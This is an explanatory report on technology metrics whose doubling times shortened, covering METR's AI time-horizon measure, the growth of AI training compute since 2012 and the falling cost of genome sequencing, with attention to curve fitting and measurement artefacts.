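# Technology metrics whose doubling times shrank and what happened next

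## Doubling times and what counts as an acceleration

Many technology metrics double at roughly constant intervals for years, but sometimes the intervals get shorter. The time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task an agent can complete about half the time, long doubled about every seven months. It has recently doubled about twice as fast, and some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Growth also accelerated in the past for other metrics, such as the computing power used to train AI, the number of genomes a dollar can sequence and the speed of computer chips. Some of those accelerations may have continued. In other cases, growth may have settled at a new steady rate or slowed again, or the apparent acceleration may have come from faulty measurement.

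METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent on the same ones, and fitted a curve for the agent's chance of success:

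p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent spends on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of a person's job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of people new to the project. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from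 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, to the models in between.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Many sources give yearly growth instead, which converts as follows, with ln for the natural logarithm:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

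The formula divides twelve months by the number of doublings in a year. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year doubles ln 5 / ln 2 = 2.32 times, so each doubling takes 12 / 2.32 = 5.2 months. Tenfold yearly growth gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* converts in the other direction, from the old seven-month doubling time to growth of about 3.3-fold a year. The same formula gives the halving time of a falling cost, so a cost that drops to a fifth of its level every year halves every 5.2 months.

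Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but on an ordinary graph it looks like an acceleration because each doubling adds as much as the whole amount already there. On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples have equal height, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In this report, an acceleration is an upward bend in such a line. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew a logarithmic graph in 1965 for what became Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He had only a handful of data points and expected the trend to last at least ten years. It has lasted more than fifty, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

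### One change of rate or many

In piecewise exponential growth, growth moves from one steady rate to a faster one and stays there, so a logarithmic graph shows two straight lines that meet at a bend. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the line curves upward along its whole length.

Superexponential growth is also hyperbolic if it would reach infinity at a finite date. This requires the doubling times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite span. A quantity that doubles once in its first year, twice in its second, three times in its third and so on is not growing hyperbolically, because it remains finite in every year even though its doubling time keeps shrinking.

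Suppose that the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The second takes 6.3 months, the third 5.67, and so on. By the usual formula for a geometric series, the first n doublings together take

7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total approaches 70 months without ever reaching it. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into just under six years, whereas a steady seven-month trend would produce ten doublings in the same 70 months.

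| Doublings completed | Growth since the start | Month reached, steady trend | Month reached, each doubling 10% shorter | Length of the latest shortened doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 7 | 7 | 7 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 21 | 19.0 | 5.7 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 35 | 28.7 | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 70 | 45.6 | 2.7 months |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 140 | 61.5 | 0.9 months |

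The two trends are hard to tell apart over the first three doublings. The accelerating one completes them two months sooner, when it is only 22% above the steady one. That gap is well inside the error of a single time horizon measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. By the time the accelerating trend has doubled ten times, it is eleven times as high as the steady one. If both began at a horizon of one hour, the accelerating trend would by then have reached 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, and the steady one 91 hours, a little over two weeks.

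*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results with a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It fitted four growth curves, including a steady exponential and a superexponential, and found that all four fitted about equally well. The exponential reached a horizon of one month of work in September 2028 on average, and the superexponential in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fitted well, as one would expect if growth were piecewise exponential. METR did find that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, but its comparison stopped with models from March 2025 and so missed much of the fast stretch.

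Forecasters must then choose a curve partly on other grounds. The timelines model of the forecasting group AI Futures has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and a value below 1 gives superexponential growth, much like the 0.9 in the worked example. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing this setting from 0.92 to 1, with the other defaults unchanged, delays the predicted arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from July 2034 to some time after 2045. One argument for values below 1 is that an artificial general intelligence, able to do any intellectual task a person can, would arguably have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls the argument good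 but adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. Forecasters cannot get that number from the history of other technologies, but they can use it to see how often a shrinking doubling time has kept shrinking.

### Before, during and after

This report compares growth rates before, during and after each acceleration, using periods that do not overlap. A long-run average that includes the fast years overstates the earlier pace and so hides part of the change. Averaging doubling times is also misleading. If the doubling time is 4 months for one year and 12 months for the next, there are four doublings in 24 months, or one every 6 months, but the average of the two doubling times is 8 months. It is safer to divide the total time by the number of doublings.

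The period before an acceleration has to be long enough to establish the earlier rate. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It found none on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but it had only about a year of earlier results, so its test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

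Four outcomes are possible. Take a measure that at first doubled every 24 months and then sped up to a doubling every 12.

- Continued acceleration: the doubling time goes on shrinking, say to 9 months and then to 6.
- New exponential: growth settles at a steady rate faster than the original one. It need not keep the fastest pace. A measure that eases back to a doubling every 16 months and stays there still belongs in this group.
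- Reversion: the doubling time returns to about 24 months, or grows longer than that.
- Measurement artefact: the apparent acceleration disappears with better data or a different sample.

Reversion is expected for a technology on an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a limit. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. METR declines to fit one to the time horizon because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. A slowdown can also happen without any limit on the technology itself. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. That share can grow very quickly only while it is small. Such a slowdown would count as a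 reversion only if the doubling time returned to about seven months; a steady doubling time of five months would be a new exponential.

Measurement artefacts need more care, because most measurement errors do not change the doubling time. If every value is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic scale moves up but its slope does not change. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, yet doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test for one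 bias, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. This would distort long horizons more than short ones and could change the slope.

A measurement error can bend a trend line only if it varies along the scale or over time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error that varies along the scale. He estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models and compared this with how long they take humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a steady pace would therefore seem to speed up in that range. By METR's revised estimates, the best models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early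 2025, at an hour, so some of the speed-up in those years may be a measurement error. Such an error is less likely to explain fast growth at longer horizons, where Fithian found the relation close to linear.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and the one for GPT-5 went up. The acceleration appeared with both suites, which is evidence that it isn't purely an artefact of the task sample, though its size changed.

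### Why the dates matter

The time horizon's doubling time in METR's revised data depends on the starting year. It is 196 days measured from 2019 (with older estimates for the first three models), 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the figures available that August to estimate each calendar year separately. He got about 185 days for 2024, barely faster than the historical rate, and about 135 days for 2025.

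Trends fitted to short windows are unreliable because each window holds few models, so a single strong or weak release near either end can change the slope substantially. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and early 2025, and said they had low confidence in a separate trend for those years. Analysts may also be tempted to choose the start date after looking at the graph. They tend to pick the low point just before a climb, which makes the line too steep. Statistical tests for a break can correct for this kind of search, but many published claims of acceleration rest on a start date chosen without such a test.

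The end date can change how an acceleration is classified. Suppose a measure doubles every 24 months for ten years, every 12 months for the next four, and every 24 months again after that. An observer in year 14 would see a new exponential, while an observer in year 20 could see that the measure had reverted to its earlier rate. But if the observer in year 20 averaged the last ten years together, they would count seven doublings in 120 months, or about one every 17 months, and mistakenly report a new exponential at a rate the measure never sustained.

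A finding of continued acceleration depends just as much on when the data end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes over more and more of AI research, and the time needed to produce each improved generation falls. Growth is superexponential while that time is falling. If the time has a minimum, growth then converges on a new and much faster exponential. A data series that ended before the minimum was reached would show continued acceleration, even if a longer series would show a new exponential.

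The most recent time-horizon measurements are also the least certain. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and when it revised the suite it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. METR therefore has the most difficulty collecting the data that could distinguish a new exponential from continued acceleration.

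## AI training compute after 2012, from databases of trained models

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model, doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s until around 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. Researchers have compiled estimates for hundreds of models, so the acceleration is well documented, but its size took longer to establish. The first widely cited doubling time for the fast period was 3.4 months, and the largest models released after 2018 soon fell far behind that pace.

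### Counting operations

Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders have to work it out. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used two methods. One counts the operations directly:

training compute = operations per example × number of examples × passes through the data

Take ResNet, an image classifier. Running the network once on one image takes 11.4 billion steps, each of which is a multiplication and an addition and so counts as two operations. Learning from the image as well triples the work. The training set had 1.2 million images and the network went through it 128 times, which gives

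11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 128 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations.

The other method needs only the hardware and the length of the run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, is often a guess. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 drew wide attention to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization and estimated that training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a direct count gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

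Agreement this close is unusual. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and other researchers have assumed different utilization rates. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) mentions that its team often assumed 10%, which would give an estimate one third as large as OpenAI's assumption would.

The choice of models affects the doubling time more than a constant percentage error in the compute estimates, which would leave it unchanged. OpenAI picked about 15 results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Each had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example through historical importance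 or more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to gather citations, so the team selected those by judgment.

Epoch AI has since expanded this database and changed its inclusion criteria. Under the current criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs over 5,000 citations to count as highly cited, and a high training cost can also qualify a model as notable. Selecting models by cost can distort the trend in notable models' compute. This is less of a problem for a trend in the five or ten largest models at each date, since a cost rule would rarely leave those out.

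### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and becoming willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large ones from the next two years used 10 to 100.

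In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues added about ten older systems, going back to 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. They expected their compute estimates for these systems to be right only to within a factor of ten. But a two-year doubling time gives about 26 doublings over 53 years, and a tenfold error at one end adds or removes only about three, so the doubling time would still be between roughly 1.8 and 2.3 years. Such an error would affect the 3.4-month figure much more, because it covered five years and few systems.

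OpenAI thought the fast trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), the company's co-founder told members of Congress that he expected the trend to continue and that existing technology allowed substantial yearly increases for at least five years.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years without a drastic change in the economy. It put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than training runs were growing, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold in a little over a year. In 3.5 to 4.5 years it would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as the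 United States had on the Manhattan Project, could sustain the trend for five or six years. Much cheaper specialized hardware might add another three or four years.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel also inferred from the same data that if compute had grown faster than people realized, then each advance in AI had needed more compute than they had thought, and the growth behind those advances was less sustainable. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon unless circumstances changed substantially.

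The 3.4-month trend ended well before Carey's financial limits. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the preceding three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

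A year later, in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser calculated what further growth at the old rate would require. By the end of 2025, training a single model would take every GPU in every data center for three years. By June 2026, it would cost more than US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

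### The trend extended to 2026

Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so this comes to 1.6 × 10²³ operations. From October 2017 to November 2026 there are 109 months, enough for 32 doublings of 3.4 months each:

1.6 × 10²³ × 2³² ≈ 7 × 10³² operations.

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. The extrapolation to November 2026 is about 1.4 million times higher. Part of that gap is because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, but the old trend would already have reached 3 × 10³¹ by then, about 55,000 times Grok 4's compute. Larger runs may have gone unreported, but even if one used ten times Grok 4's compute, the extrapolation would still be more than 100,000 times higher.

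No existing data center could come close to performing 7 × 10³² operations in a training run. The largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At one-third utilization, nine months of training there would yield about 10²⁸ operations. Roughly 60,000 such data centers would be needed to perform 7 × 10³² in the same time.

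### A slowdown or two groups of models

Sevilla and colleagues suggested why the OpenAI figure had failed. Their larger dataset gave a doubling time of 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, and 5.7 months for most models from then until early 2022. They also separated out 16 unusually large models, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo program in late 2015, and found that compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months.

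The acceleration around 2010 is well supported. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead changes the doubling time for the whole set of models from 5.6 months to 5.7, so the result does not depend on a carefully chosen date. After 2009, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models. Among models that set a new record for compute, the doubling time also fell, from about 20 months to about 7, although only seven models set records between 2009 and 2016.

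Sevilla and colleagues wanted to see why OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time, so they analyzed their own data from the same period, which ran from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, in December 2017. They then compared that period with the years that followed.

| Models | To December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
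| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |

The 3.7-month doubling time for all models nearly matches OpenAI's result. One explanation is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that large companies began a separate group of very expensive projects in late 2015, with compute well above the existing trend. A line through both groups would be too steep, because it runs from ordinary models in the early years to exceptional ones in the last two years. If so, growth in compute for regular-scale models hardly changed, with doubling times of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after.

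Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-group explanation because it fitted the years after 2017 better and because the large projects had budgets far outside the earlier pattern. Outside estimates were $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. But the team had picked out the large models by eye before setting a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. Other thresholds gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months for the large group, so its slower growth does not depend on the exact threshold.

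For all models, the table gives a longer doubling time over the whole period than in either part, which neither explanation fully accounts for. This can happen because each part has its own fitted line, and the lines do not meet. The line for the years to December 2017 ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the next one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop flattens a single line fitted through the whole decade. It occurs because the earlier period ended with a run of exceptionally large systems and the later sample contained many more ordinary ones, not because typical models suddenly shrank. Excluding the large-scale models only reduces the drop to about fivefold, so the short-period rates for regular-scale models are probably too high as well.

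For the same reason, the change in doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months is weak evidence of a general slowdown. The 95% confidence intervals, 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, mostly overlap. The evidence is stronger for the large-scale models, whose intervals of 2.1 to 3.5 months and 5.4 to 14.6 months do not overlap. Growth at the frontier therefore slowed after 2017 under either explanation. Whether growth also slowed for ordinary models is still disputed.

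### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two systems account for much of the change at the frontier. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the database, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that within the year. AlphaGo Zero made the trend line steeper in OpenAI's data because it came near the end of the series, but both systems make the line flatter in a series that starts in 2016 because they come near the beginning.

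The measured doubling time can depend heavily on which models are chosen as endpoints. Training compute grew about 3,100-fold in the 93 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every eight months. Measured from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the doubling time is 5.8 months, because GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero but used only about twice as much compute by these estimates.

Sevilla and colleagues tested how the two programs affected the doubling time of training compute for record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. With the programs included, the doubling time was 8.5 months in their table of results, though their text describes it as about a year. Without them, it was 7.5 months, and a steady exponential explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%. Removing them also raised the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because smaller models then counted as records.

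There is a good argument for leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because both learned by reinforcement learning and used most of their compute to simulate games of Go for training data, which was unusual at the time. But they were real training runs that cost money, and discarding the points that fit worst will always make a trend smoother. AlphaGo Zero also isn't the only reason for OpenAI's short doubling time. OpenAI estimated that AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, and that Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from late 2016 that used AI to design neural networks, took 22. That is a doubling every 4.2 months before either AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero existed.

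In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 models released since 2010, more than three times as many as in the 2022 paper. It defined the frontier as the ten largest models at any date, which is simpler than the earlier threshold and less sensitive to outliers. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 whether or not the data included the two unusual programs. It slowed to 3.3-fold a year (a doubling time of 7.0 months) with them and to 4.2-fold (5.8 months) without them.

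Epoch AI tentatively suggested a cause. Before about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Runs above about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

### A new exponential

Growth slowed but did not return to the old rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The uncertainty range is about fourfold to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

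Training compute moved to a new exponential. Its doubling time fell from about 21 months before 2010 to perhaps four in the middle of the 2010s, then lengthened to between five and six. That is still about a quarter of the earlier figure, and the faster growth has lasted well over a decade. Growth did accelerate, but the published doubling time of 3.4 months was partly an artefact of a small sample that ended with extreme cases.

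Continued acceleration does not fit the frontier data. In 2024 Epoch AI compared a steady exponential with a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, and with curves that allowed one change of growth rate. It repeated the comparison on about a thousand random resamples of the data. For frontier models, the hyperbolic curve never fit the resamples better than the steady exponential, while a curve with a single slowdown always did. For the wider set of notable models, no curve was clearly better than a steady exponential, and Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration.

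The fivefold annual growth since 2020 isn't clear evidence of a renewed speed-up from the 4.2-fold rate after 2018, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the newer figure covers only language models. Language models also had a brief acceleration. Compute in notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, doubling every 3.7 months, as they rose from a low base. Growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 brought language models level with the largest AI systems of any kind.

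Growth in training compute appeared to have stalled in 2021 because AlphaGo Zero had set an unusually high record and the rest of the field took time to catch up. Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in three years, which suggested that growth had returned to its earlier, slower rate or fallen below it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI calculated that steady growth from GPT-3 would have given 10²⁵ operations for that month at a fourfold yearly rate and 3 × 10²⁵ at a fivefold rate.

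### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Since 2018, the growth of training compute has had three main sources. Epoch AI estimated how fast each one grew among frontier models.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 16 months | about 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 20 months | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 24 months | about 27% |

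The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the three factors multiply. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack data on different factors. Chip speed doubled about every two years, roughly the pace at which training compute grew before deep learning. Most of the growth beyond that pace therefore came from using more chips and running them for longer.

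Run length is likely to reach a limit first. A developer who starts a run usually commits to the algorithms and chips of that date, while both keep improving. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed day. Starting earlier allows more training but means using less efficient technology. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold. The value of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

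L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

which is greatest when L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Anything longer wastes money compared with waiting for better technology. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range from August 2025 to September 2029.

If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would still grow exponentially, but annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centers.

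The more serious limit is cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.1. They used amortized costs, charging each run only for the part of the chips' working life it used. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for cost growth is 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending thus accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth.

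If spending on the largest runs stopped rising, training compute could grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which rises 1.49-fold a year. Training compute would then double every 21 months, returning to almost exactly its rate before 2010. The faster growth has lasted because developers have kept increasing their budgets by large multiples, which they can't do indefinitely.

Spending on computing has so far kept growing for longer than many people expected. Greg Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, compared with about $30 million in 2017 (Quartz, 2026), which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing budget for 2026 would exceed the $20 billion that Carey treated as the most a private company could spend on a single experiment.

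Leading developers have also been able to take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can expand only as fast as the total supply grows. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

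### Unpublished runs

Estimates of training compute have become less reliable as developers have disclosed less. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For some of the others, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Calculations based on older models also overstate a newer model's compute, because better algorithms let the newer model reach the same score with less. Epoch AI left Gemini 2.0 Pro without an estimate for this reason. Because the method assumes that better models used more compute, its estimates are not independent evidence that they did.

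Errors in the most recent estimates can change the calculated doubling time, but only modestly. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 10,000-fold growth since 2020, or 13.3 doublings. If the latest estimates were all three times too high and the early ones were correct, there would have been only 11.7 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be 5.9 months instead of 5.2.

The database is least informative about the last two years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4 used only slightly more. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, although fivefold annual growth would have raised the record about tenfold in the 17 months after Grok-3. Either developers' final runs have been growing more slowly, or developers have made larger ones without releasing enough information for an estimate. A growth rate fitted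 to all the data since 2020 could hide a recent change in either direction.

Developers may have changed how they use their chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes heavy spending on experiments to find better training methods before a company commits to a large run. Grok 4 had learned from more data than any other model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The database counts only final training runs, so a company that moved half its chips from those runs to experiments would appear to be slowing down, even if its total computing power and the abilities of its models were growing as fast as before.

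## Genome sequencing costs after 2008, from the accounts of sequencing centres

Genome sequencing sped up more sharply than training compute did, but only for about four years. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the estimated cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $7.1 million to $7,743, halving about every five months. It had halved about every 20 months before then, and afterwards it returned to that pace or a slower one. The figures are unusually detailed because they come from the accounts of the laboratories that did the work, but those laboratories changed what they were producing over time.

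### What the series measures

The main series is *DNA Sequencing Costs: Data*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The institute collected costs from the large sequencing centers it funded, at first every six months and later every quarter. It funded twelve centers in 2000 but only three from 2008 to 2015, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, one of whom maintains the series. Their budget table does not name the centers.

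NHGRI counts what it calls production costs, which include labor, administration, chemicals, overhead, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out computer equipment, quality assessment, the development of new methods and the management of individual projects. It also leaves out most of the analysis, such as assembling the fragments into a genome and finding where that genome differs from others.

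The centers reported their cost per megabase, which is a million bases, or letters, of raw DNA sequence. NHGRI then calculated the cost per genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

A human genome has about 3,000 megabases. Machines read DNA in short, overlapping fragments, so they have to read each base several times on average to fill gaps and correct errors. This average is called coverage, and shorter fragments need more of it. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage until October 2007, 10-fold for January 2008 and 30-fold from April 2008. In October 2007, a megabase cost $397.09, which gives $397.09 × 3,000 × 6 = $7.15 million per genome.

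For much of the period, the human-sized genome in the series was hypothetical. The centers were sequencing chickens, honeybees and gut microbes, and human DNA became the majority of their output only in 2009. A real project could cost more than the series implied. The dog genome, published in 2005 and about as large as a human one, cost about $30 million. The series estimate for a human-sized genome that October was $13.8 million, but it used a single quarter's costs, while some of the dog sequencing was done in earlier quarters, when costs were higher.

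The series ends in May 2022 at $525 per genome, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. (Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table gives $562 for that month, but a comparison with their costs per megabase shows that its values from 2016 on are placed three rows too late.) The last entries are based on very little sequencing. In each of the final two quarters the centers produced about 2 million megabases, enough for 23 human genomes at 30-fold coverage, compared with enough for 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019. NHGRI now spreads its projects over many research groups. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single series will replace this one, because different machines now produce different kinds of data.

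### How parallel machines cut the cost

Until late 2007, the cost series covered only Sanger sequencing. Technicians prepared each DNA fragment and ran its reaction separately, then passed the products through a thin capillary that sorted them by length to reveal the order of the bases. Each read gave 500 to 600 bases. Doubling the number of reads nearly doubled the number of reactions and capillary runs.

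The newer machines fix millions of fragments to a surface or to tiny beads and copy each one in place until its signal is strong enough for a camera to detect. Chemicals then flow over all the fragments at once, and the camera records the next stretch of every fragment in the same image. All the fragments share the cost of the run:

cost per base = cost of a run / (number of fragments × bases read per fragment)

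If a manufacturer fits twice as many fragments onto the same surface, the cost per base falls by almost half.

By the institute's figures, this cut the cost of a read 176-fold between October 2007 and April 2008. In October, a 500-base Sanger read cost about 20 cents, at $397 per megabase. In April, a 75-base read on the new machines cost about a tenth of a cent, at $15.03 per megabase. But the new reads were less than a sixth as long, so the cost per base fell only 26-fold. A genome also needed five times as much coverage, which reduced the saving per genome to 5.3-fold.

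The cost of sequencing kept falling as manufacturers improved the new machines. It halved every 2.7 months in the year to October 2008, every 5.3 months in the following year, every 9.4 months in the year after that and every 6.3 months in the year to October 2011. The halving time shrank in one step and then mostly lengthened.

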